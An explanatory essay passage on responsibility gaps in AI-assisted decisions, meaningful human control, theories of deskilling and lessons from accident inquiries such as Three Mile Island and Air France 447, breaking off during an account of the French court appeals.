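
### Is there really a gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, some accept that they exist but see little cause for concern, and the rest are concerned but disagree about whether anyone can fill them.

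Himmelreich (2019), one of the sceptics, argues that the argument about weapons wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. For example, a commander who sends such a weapon into a village has a good deal of control over whether villagers die, even if he has none over which ones. Himmelreich uses the case of weapons to support the more general idea that people can be responsible because they are in command. A general whose subordinates are all human is in a similar position, since he doesn't choose each target either.

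In the hospital case, this argument applies mainly to the manager who put the software on the ward, and less to the nurse, who doesn't command the software and had no part in choosing it. Even the manager may have an excuse, because control is only one of the two conditions for responsibility. If he commissioned careful tests and the results were good, he controlled whether the ward used the software but had no reason to expect the overdose.

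Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher reconstructs the argument, there is no gap if someone can trace the harm to a responsible person. If nobody can, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame either, then the demand to blame someone was mistaken and there is still no gap, just as people don't speak of one when lightning strikes a house. Tigard also thinks that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology, and that it may be appropriate to hold some machines responsible in some ways.

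But unlike a lightning strike, replacing a doctor with software is a hospital's choice. If a doctor had worked out the dose, the patient could have questioned her and perhaps blamed her. If software worked it out and nobody answers for it, he has lost something, even if it would be wrong to blame anyone who is left. Defenders of the gap still have to say how much this loss matters, and *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* presses them on this and on when exactly a gap is supposed to occur.

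The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will cause some harms for which nobody is culpable, and compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge. If the engineers took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller ask that new technology reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and that its makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to letting engineers set the acceptable failure rate. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to rely only on what the profession considers reasonable.

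Kiener (2025) reverses Matthias's conclusion and argues that AI leads to "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. This fits the overdose well, since the developers could have tested the software with missing results, the manager could have asked what happens when the laboratory is slow, and the nurse could have looked for a test. The practical difficulty is then to decide what each owes the patient. But a patient who has lost his hearing may feel that three small oversights are out of proportion to the injury. Many people can be slightly at fault while nobody deserves blame as serious as the harm, so an abundance of responsible people doesn't rule out a culpability gap.

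In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue that much of this dispute repeats an older one about the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, with which people respond to each other's conduct. One view is that resentment is appropriate because the person is in fact responsible, so no change of custom could make a blameless nurse blameworthy. Another is that people are responsible because a shared practice of resentment and forgiveness treats them as such, so a society that comes to hold people responsible in new ways may close the gap. If they are right, more facts about the software would not settle the disagreement between Matthias and his critics.

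### Shared and strict liability

Several proposals would fill the gap by extending familiar kinds of responsibility. The philosopher Sven Nyholm compares people who direct machines to people who direct other people, and others compare them to the owners of trained animals. Danaher notes in a 2016 blog post, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, that the law already has doctrines for people who use others to commit crimes, and that lawyers have begun to apply these to weapons. All these comparisons suit someone who directs the machine. The nurse is in nearly the opposite position, because the software directs her and she can only object.

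Responsibility could also belong to a group. Hospitals and companies can make decisions and admit mistakes, so it makes sense to blame the whole organization even when no member deserves much blame. The philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems much like such groups. However, an AI system has no money to pay a victim unless someone provides it, and it is unclear what anyone would gain by blaming the system.

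Nyholm and Lang, writing with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby in 2023, accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps that do serious moral harm. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. The developers and the hospital might agree in advance to apologise for any wrong dose and put it right. Such an agreement is fair only if the people with the most power over the software take the largest share, and it is voluntary only if a nurse, for example, can decline without losing her job.

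Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody was at fault, so the patient could receive compensation without having to show that anyone was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not oppose such rules, but they warn against relying on them alone. A rich company may pay and carry on, and careless work that harms nobody goes unpunished. Still, a company that must pay for every overdose has a reason to prevent overdoses, including those for which nobody could prove fault. Strict liability can therefore close the compensation gap and may reduce accidents. But it doesn't make anyone culpable, and the company can pay without explaining anything to the patient.

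### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and a person is left with something to regret whatever she does. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had one ventilator for two patients.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can persuade themselves that there was a right answer, which rewards self-deception. They can make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which may bring them more guilt and blame than anyone deserves. Or they can delegate the choice to someone else, who then has to live with it. A machine can take over the choice without suffering, at least with present technology, but people escape the burden only if nobody then insists on holding a human responsible. Danaher therefore thinks the responsibility gap can be valuable.

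One objection, a view held by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who delegate a choice remain responsible for the outcome. Danaher illustrates it with hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget between treatments. They would have been responsible had they divided it themselves, so on this view they are still responsible when they use a machine. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice itself could not be, just as two parties can reasonably submit a dispute to an arbitrator without being responsible for the verdict. He adds that people shouldn't bear full responsibility for a tragic choice even when they make it themselves.

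Another objection is that organisations will pass ordinary decisions off as tragic ones and use the machine to avoid responsibility. Danaher acknowledges this danger. Before people delegate a choice, he wants them to discuss openly whether it is tragic and whether the machine is reliable, and he suggests insurance funds to compensate anyone harmed. He also warns that people who delegate too many moral choices may get worse at making them, which other philosophers call moral deskilling.

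His argument doesn't cover the overdose, because giving the correct dose didn't require anyone to break one obligation to meet another. It would apply if two patients needed the last vial of the drug.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people, not computers, should stay in control of lethal force, but nobody had worked out in detail what this meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition that they also intended for civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

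Some philosophers argue that having a human in the loop is not enough to keep a system under human control. The person may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, or may misjudge what the machine can do. They also argue that the person need not be close to the action, since someone who set up the system long before can still control it in the sense that matters.

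Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their definition of meaningful human control from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave his house, so the process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to reasons well enough. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

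The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that gets the right result meets the condition only if it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

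The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which we trace responsibility back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

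A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander uses a weapon because it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, the weapon serves her reasons and she understands what she is doing. She is culpable because she has meaningful control over it. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so people who disagree about that may disagree about whether a system is under control.

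### The two conditions on the ward

The dosing software recommends the normal dose if a patient's kidneys are healthy and a lower dose if a test has shown that they are failing. It does not meet the tracking condition when the kidneys are failing but nobody has tested them, because it still recommends the normal dose although everyone on the ward would want a lower one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the condition to the people and the machine together, so the ward could meet it even with faulty software. The nurses might reliably notice a missing test and wait for a result. The hospital could also program the pump not to start without a kidney test from the past twelve hours. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a separate lane, free of cyclists, for self-driving cars that cannot deal with cyclists safely.

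To see how tracing can fail, suppose now that one of the developers had discovered how the software treats missing tests.

| Person | Knows how the software treats missing tests? | Expects to answer for a wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | No, because she assumes that the ward checks |
| Hospital manager | No, because he assumes that the software sees the current state of the kidneys | Yes |
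| Nurse | No | Yes |

All the necessary knowledge exists, but no single person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who feel responsible for it, and they conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. On the ward, the developer could close the gap by phoning the pharmacist in charge of dosing to tell them about the missing tests. The pharmacist would then meet both requirements, and the system would pass the tracing condition even before anyone corrected the software. It would still fail the tracking condition until someone acted on the warning.

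Someone can still be to blame when tracing fails. The developer knew about a dangerous fault and told no one at the hospital, and the manager bought the software without asking how it worked. Both look negligent, as Kiener's argument would suggest. Tracing is more useful for finding faults in how an organisation has divided its knowledge and duties than for deciding whom to blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly intend this use, since they want to ensure that there are always people who can prevent the harm.

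### Can a supervisor in name only satisfy tracing?

Organisations often respond to worries about responsibility by requiring someone to approve each output, and sometimes the law obliges them to. Suppose the nurse has twenty seconds to approve each dose and cannot see laboratory results on her screen. Whether her approval helps to satisfy the tracing condition depends on what she knows and how strictly one reads the definition.

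If nobody has told her about the missing tests, she doesn't understand the system. The hospital might reply that she was "in a position to understand" it, because page 41 of the manual mentions the problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this kind of reply for military commanders. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators were trained. They conclude that official procedures can require commanders to assess all this without giving them the ability to do so.

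Suppose instead that the hospital has trained her well, so she knows that the software misses failing kidneys when there is no test and that she will have to answer for a wrong dose. She meets both requirements as the 2018 paper words them, and the system satisfies the tracing condition. But she can't see whether this patient has had a test, so she can't tell which doses to refuse. Read literally, the condition could be met by a hospital that trains a supervisor but doesn't give her the means to do the job.

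The 2018 paper's own commentary rules this out, because it calls for people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's later version of the condition explicitly requires that the person have the capacity to comply with her role. The nurse therefore fails the condition until the hospital gives her the results and enough time to read them.

Even that may not be enough, because after a thousand nights on which the software was right, a person may start approving its decisions without checking them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that designers need psychological research to find out whether people can, in practice, do what a role requires. Whether a system meets the tracing condition is therefore partly an empirical question, and an organisation can't answer it by pointing to a job description.

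People who supervise in name only may still be responsible for having accepted the role. Van den Hoven argues that before a pilot enters a cockpit, he should check, or have someone else check, whether its systems will let him do what he ought to do. Suppose a senior doctor agrees to approve 300 doses a night when she knows that she can properly review only 20. She may be unable to catch a particular overdose when it happens, but like the drunk driver, she helped to create that situation, and she could have refused the role. The nurse probably had no such choice, since the hospital installed the software and made confirming doses part of her job. Responsibility then falls on the people who designed the job. If the hospital blames the nurse anyway, she is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she could hardly control.

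## What is lost when a skill is lost: theories of deskilling

A nurse who used to work out doses herself and now only confirms the software's may be slower at arithmetic. The hospital may no longer pay extra for someone who can do it. She may also have lost the habit of asking whether a dose is right for the patient. Psychologists have mostly studied the decline in ability, sociologists and economists the changes in jobs and pay, and philosophers the loss of judgment. They all call the loss deskilling, so it is easy to mistake a finding about pay for one about ability.

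### Planning the work and doing it

Harry Braverman, a Marxist and former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers take the planning out of workers' jobs and leave them only to carry out instructions. One of his main examples was the machine shop. A machinist used to receive a drawing of a metal part, decide which cuts to make, in what order and at what speed, and then make them. With numerical control, a program steers the cutting tool, and a programmer in an office makes those decisions beforehand. The machine's operator loads the metal, starts the program and watches.

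This division makes labour cheaper. Braverman took the reasoning from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage, who pointed out that a firm that gives a whole job to one craftsman pays a craftsman's wage even for the easy parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-hour job includes two hours of work that require a machinist at $40 an hour and eight that anyone could do at $15 an hour. Hiring the machinist for the whole job costs $400, while splitting it costs $80 for the skilled part and $120 for the rest, or $200 in total.

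The division also shifts control from workers to managers. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", complained that workers deliberately worked slowly and that managers couldn't prove it while only the workers knew how long a job should take. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge and hand it back as instructions. Once managers have it, they can set the pace and replace anyone who refuses to keep to it. Braverman thought office workers were going through the same change. Carter recounts in *Defending Marx and Braverman* that this put Braverman at odds with the view that workforces were becoming more skilled.

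Braverman's claim is about power and doesn't depend on workers forgetting their skills. When the programmer first takes over, the machinist still knows how to plan a cut, but the firm no longer lets him do it. Regular practice on an old lathe would address Bainbridge's worry that skills fade without use, but it wouldn't give the machinist back any say over his work. An airline captain may be in the opposite position, with rusty manual flying skills but the same rank, salary and authority as before. Detecting both kinds of loss would take a skills test as well as a study of pay and authority. Shoshana Zuboff later studied such shifts from the workers' side, through fieldwork in mills and offices.

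Some Marxists think the debate has overemphasised control. In *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, Cohen observes that control became the dominant theme of the literature after Braverman, and wants to return the focus to exploitation, or how firms get more value out of labour than they pay for.

### Did work become less skilled?

During the 1980s many sociologists came to reject the idea that work as a whole was losing skill. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticised the idea on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, and Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence a year later. Much of the disagreement is about what follows when a craft declines.

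Suppose an economy has 20 machinists, whose jobs rate 8 for skill, and 80 labourers, whose jobs rate 2. The average is 3.2. New machines then reduce the machinists' jobs to a rating of 4. Over the same years, 30 technicians' jobs with a rating of 5 replace 30 of the labouring jobs. The average rises to 3.3, even though every machinist's job now requires half the skill it did. A researcher could therefore correctly report either deskilling or a slight rise in skill, depending on whether they studied only the machinists or only the average.

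Many crafts disappeared in Britain and the United States, but industrialisation may have created as many skills as it destroyed. Almost all researchers who used independent ratings of jobs, such as those in the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, found a modest rise in average skill. Braverman had considered that many workers might lose skill while the average rose, but these researchers found no meaningful split of that kind.

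Skill is hard to measure, though, which is a problem for both sides. Spenner separated the complexity of a job from the worker's freedom to decide how to do it, and a job can gain one while losing the other. Schooling is a poor measure of either, because employers sometimes require a degree for work that people without degrees used to do. The official ratings are also flawed, because successive editions of the *Dictionary* kept much of their old text, as Autor and Thompson note in *Expertise* (2025). A comparison of two editions may therefore show little change partly because nobody rewrote the entry.

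Braverman's argument about power has held up better than his argument about skill. Historians found that scientific management reduced workers' skills only slightly, but that managers did take over the organisation of work from the traditional crafts.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson set out to explain why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. They assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, and that a worker must be able to do every task in her occupation that a machine doesn't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, newcomers still have to master the hard ones, and workers spend more time on them. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify and their competition pushes pay down.

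In the mathematical version, expert tasks are ranked by difficulty from 0 to 1, and every occupation also includes generic tasks that anyone can do. An occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6 is open only to workers with expertise of at least 0.6. Machines take over expert tasks from the easiest upward. When they have reached 0.3, the worker still needs expertise of 0.6, and her pay has risen because the machines make her more productive. When they reach 0.6, only generic tasks remain, and her pay falls to that of every other job that requires no expertise. Steady technical progress can therefore raise an occupation's pay for years and then cut it. In this model, every advance increases total output but leaves somebody worse off.

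Inventory clerks used to track stock and compute prices, which took training, and to count and shelve goods, which didn't. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how inventory software and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing, leaving work that many more people could do. Computers also changed accounting clerks' work, but there the software took over the simpler tasks.

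| Occupation | What computers took over | What remained | US jobs, 1980 to 2018 | Hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock, computing prices | Counting, stocking shelves | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |
| Accounting clerks | Filing, basic arithmetic | Difficult reconciliations, problem-solving | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |

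Within one occupation, automation can also lower the skill required at one time and raise it at another. In 2013 an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse said "we are machines, we are robots". Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. The remaining jobs, though fewer, may become more technical and better paid.

To test the idea on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that didn't rely on wages or schooling, so they used the words in official job descriptions. A word signals expertise if it is rare and belongs to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in all sorts of writing, so it signals less expertise. They then matched task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared. Dispatchers had lost an expert task,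 rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits. Proofreaders had lost an inexpert one, placing proof and copy side by side on a reading board.

Wages rose by about 18% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's expertise, and employment moved in the opposite direction to expertise, as the model predicts. However, changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the variation in wage changes that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The measure also probably understates managers' expertise, because their job descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson accept that employment in occupations like accounting clerk may have fallen for another reason, namely that firms did not want much more of the work once it became cheaper.

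The inventory clerks fit Braverman's account of cheapened labour, but the accounting clerks contradict it, at least on pay. Pay doesn't measure control, though, and a well-paid clerk may still have to follow a procedure that a software company designed. Job descriptions also don't show what people can do. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived, which led to lower wages and many more drivers. A veteran driver may remember the streets as well as ever, but he has lost his advantage over newcomers, who never had to learn them.

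The model also assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. This simplification is reasonable for studying wages, but it leaves out the plant operator who has to take over when the controller fails.

### Moral deskilling

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the sociologists' debate to ethics. She is concerned with moral skills, such as noticing that a patient who says he is fine is in fact frightened, or recognising when a rule shouldn't apply. She considers these skills essential for practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act on it. In the Aristotelian tradition, people develop this ability through practice, much as they learn an instrument. If a machine takes over the decisions, people get less practice and may lose their moral skills (deskilling)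 or never develop them (never-skilling, which the philosopher Charles Ess calls "no-skilling").

Soldiers are a common example. In an earlier paper, *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), Vallor argued that automated weapons could cause moral deskilling even with a human on the loop. Watching a weapon select targets and being able to stop it is a different practice from having to decide whether to shoot. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Güneysu similarly argues that soldiers acquire many military virtues by repetition on the job, and expects autonomous weapons to weaken these virtues.

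Delegation can also free time for moral practice. If a robot takes over the lifting and washing for a woman who cares for her elderly father, she may have the time and patience to talk to him and become better at understanding what he needs. Or she may visit less often. Vallor thinks machines could help people build moral skill in this way, but that neither the market nor the wider culture currently encourages it. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, expects people who delegate moral decisions to lose the skill unless they make an effort to keep it.

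More practice isn't always better. The paper *A Taste of Armageddon* considers whether autonomous weapons could spare soldiers from moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that killing in combat can cause. It treats this injury as a deterioration of character. If that is right, some of the experience that is supposed to build a soldier's judgment may damage it instead, and handing part of the work to machines may protect it.

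The argument for moral deskilling combines a philosophical claim, that moral judgment develops only through experience, with an empirical one, that delegating particular decisions to a machine reduces that judgment. Researchers at the Australian National University, in their *TWCF Project Description*, propose testing the empirical claim with psychological experiments, because the technology is too new for anyone to have followed its users for years. Such experiments will need a way to score moral skill, which is harder than recording a pilot's deviation from the correct altitude because people who disagree about a moral decision will also disagree about who made it well.

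### Delegating only when judgment runs short

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest how people might delegate without losing their judgment. An opaque system is one whose users can't see how it gets from its input to its output. They treat judgment as a limited resource, which tiredness and stress use up and rest restores. In their view, a commander should use an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of the judgment she needs for her own decisions, and if neither her colleagues nor a more predictable machine can relieve her.

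In their main example, an enemy is massing vehicles and drones but hasn't attacked. The commander can handle this herself. If the enemy then opens a second front, she may start making mistakes without noticing them. At that point she could let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles and drones while she makes the other decisions.

Wood and Rebera argue that a person limits deskilling if she delegates only what she can't manage. They imagine her judgment as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. If she has delegated anything, she should finish the day close to 0. If she has plenty left, she delegated too early and should learn from the mistake. They admit that she may still lose a particular skill if she always hands over the same task first because that frees the most judgment, and they know of no sure way to prevent this. They hope that reflecting on her abilities will help, and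 that she may gain enough judgment to make up for the technical skill she loses.

The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody has built the meter and a tired commander has to estimate how tired she is. A commander who finishes close to 0 has little judgment left if the system fails in the last hour. Novices use up more judgment on each decision than veterans do, so under the rule they would delegate sooner, although they need the practice most. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by advising inexperienced commanders to put off using opaque systems if they can. A business would have a further reason to ignore the rule, since delegating only when its staff are nearly exhausted means giving up the cheaper or better output it bought the system for.

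### Calculators and writing

People who doubt that deskilling matters often compare AI with older tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful, because they would stop exercising their memories. Perhaps it did, but few readers would give up writing to be able to recite long poems. Many adults likewise can't do long division any more and don't miss it. A review of Vallor's later book, *Technology and the Virtues*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly argues that human virtues have always depended on the available tools. Its example is courage, which people exercised differently when they steered canoes by the stars than they do on a commercial airliner.

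The comparison shows that losing a skill isn't always a harm. It is less reassuring about AI, because people can hand over more of their judgement and may find the result harder to check. Someone with a calculator still decides what to calculate, and can catch most typing errors with a rough estimate. For example, 38 times 52 must be near 40 times 50, or 2,000, so a display of 19,760 is obviously wrong. The nurse can't check a drug dose this way unless she knows how the patient's kidneys affect it. Writing preserves what someone thought, but the reader must still decide whether to believe it. An AI assistant can choose the calculation, draft the argument and recommend what to do.

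Autor and Thompson think AI is special because it can learn from examples, not because it outperforms people, which pocket calculators also do. They think this lets it take on tasks that people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a friend in a baby photograph. Such tasks therefore seem harder to check as well. If nobody can state the rule, nobody can compare the machine's answer with it, so the checker needs either the skill itself or some independent evidence.

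Calculators and writing are also favourable examples, since nearly everyone who uses them benefits. But factories put the British handloom weavers' workshops out of business soon after 1815. Cloth became no harder to get, but this did little to help the weavers, and working-class living standards took about five decades to begin rising.

### When a lost skill matters

People may need a skill as a fallback, depending on whether the machine can fail, whether anything else can replace it in time, and how much harm the failure would do. Long division is hardly needed as a fallback, because there is nearly always another calculator. A warship whose enemy may jam satellite signals does need people who can navigate by the stars, but a few officers are enough, so most of the crew can lose the skill without danger.

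A second machine can take over when the first fails, but there may still be nobody able to tell whether either machine is right. A taxi passenger needs little skill to judge satellite navigation, because she can see whether she has arrived. A patient given too much of a drug may not know until his hearing is damaged, so someone has to recognise the error before then. People can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves, as an editor does with a novel, but judging software's answer on a lung scan is very close to reading the scan. Anyone who has to answer for a machine's output therefore needs enough skill to judge it, even if the machine never breaks down.

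Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. A pupil who doesn't know that 7 times 8 is 56 will struggle to see that x² + 15x + 56 is (x + 7)(x + 8), even with a calculator. Automating the simple entries in accounting clerks' work made the job require more expertise, but beginners may also have learned to recognise a suspicious account by making those entries. Autor and Thompson's model can't show this problem because it assumes a fixed supply of expertise and leaves out how new experts are trained. Researchers can look for such a loss before the older experts retire by running experiments that take the aid away from learners.

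People also value some skills for their own sake. Ess thinks that practical judgment is central to a good life, so someone who handed all her moral decisions to a machine would be worse off even if the decisions were good. People still learn the piano despite recordings, and a machinist can still plan his own cuts in a home workshop. Moral judgment is harder to keep up as a hobby because it develops through decisions that really affect someone.

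A skill that matters in none of these ways may still have been somebody's living. If satellite navigation is reliable, a city may lose very little when its taxi drivers no longer know the streets, but veteran drivers still lose part of their income. Compensation or training for other work would help them more than a rule requiring new drivers to memorise the map.

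## What accident inquiries and court cases show

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what the person and the machine each did, sometimes to a fraction of a second. These reconstructions are some of the most detailed evidence of how people share control with machines when lives depend on it. Investigators list everything that contributed to the accident so that others can prevent similar ones. But a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and a civil jury may have to divide the fault into percentages.

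### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish thinks the rules and the design of automated systems steer blame towards the operator, so she means more than scapegoating. Under American regulations the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

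Her earliest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed, but someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the backup water couldn't get through. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that showed directly how much was left, so they inferred the amount from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without proper cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

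Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that these accounts leave out the part managers and designers played. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble but had kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had built a control room that misled its operators.

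The headline was true, since the operators did turn a small accident into a large one, but it was misleading because it named only the last people to act. Elish's evidence about public blame is thin, as she quotes a few news stories and a documentary and doesn't measure the coverage as a whole. The commission described systemic problems at the plant and recommended better control-room design, so the operators look more like a crumple zone in the press than in the official findings. Elish says her subject is how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, but she expects those perceptions to influence official reports and the law.

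Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses while the screen showed that no dose had been delivered. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because they could not see the fault. The accidents also did not become public until almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it.

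### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used data from the recorders to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

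The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had left two copilots in the cockpit while he rested. The less experienced one, with 2,936 flying hours, had the controls, and his colleague was monitoring.

Shortly after 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic engine control did too. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

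The aircraft began to roll, and the pilot flying corrected it with large sidestick movements while also pulling the nose up. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. His colleague said within about ten seconds that they had lost the speed readings, and then asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

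Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a synthetic voice began repeating the word "stall". An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots learn to respond by lowering the nose in their first hours of training. The pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

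The investigators found serious errors by the crew. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which pilots set a known nose angle and engine thrust until they have worked out which readings are right. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. A simulation of about the first 50 seconds showed that if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but its altitude would have changed little. In Endsley's terms, the crew noticed the failure almost at once but never understood the state of the system.

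But the cockpit's design made the situation harder to understand. The pilots received no message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent, and they had no instrument showing the angle of attack. The flight director, a pair of lines on the display that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times and at one stage called for a climb. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it depended on. About two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right action, but this made the readings valid again and restarted the warning.

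Training and maintenance contributed too. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace this type of probe, and the first aircraft received new ones the day before flight 447 took off. European regulators had studied the icing problem and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

Elish repeats the journalist William Langewiesche's suggestion that deskilling was a main reason the copilots failed to recover from the stall. The BEA's findings on training fit never-skilling at least as well, because the copilots may never have learned to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. One crash isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. The pilot flying held a glider licence, so he had flown without an autopilot, though not in anything like an A330 at that altitude.

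### The French courts change their minds

The BEA does not apportion blame, so the courts had to decide who was responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019 (Airbus, 2026), but Airbus and Air France still went on trial for involuntary manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted both in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the judges found that the companies had made some errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

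The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial, but they then appealed, and at the second trial in late 2025 they asked for convictions. According to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025), they argued that Airbus had underestimated the danger of faulty probes and told airline crews too little about it, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for the emergency.

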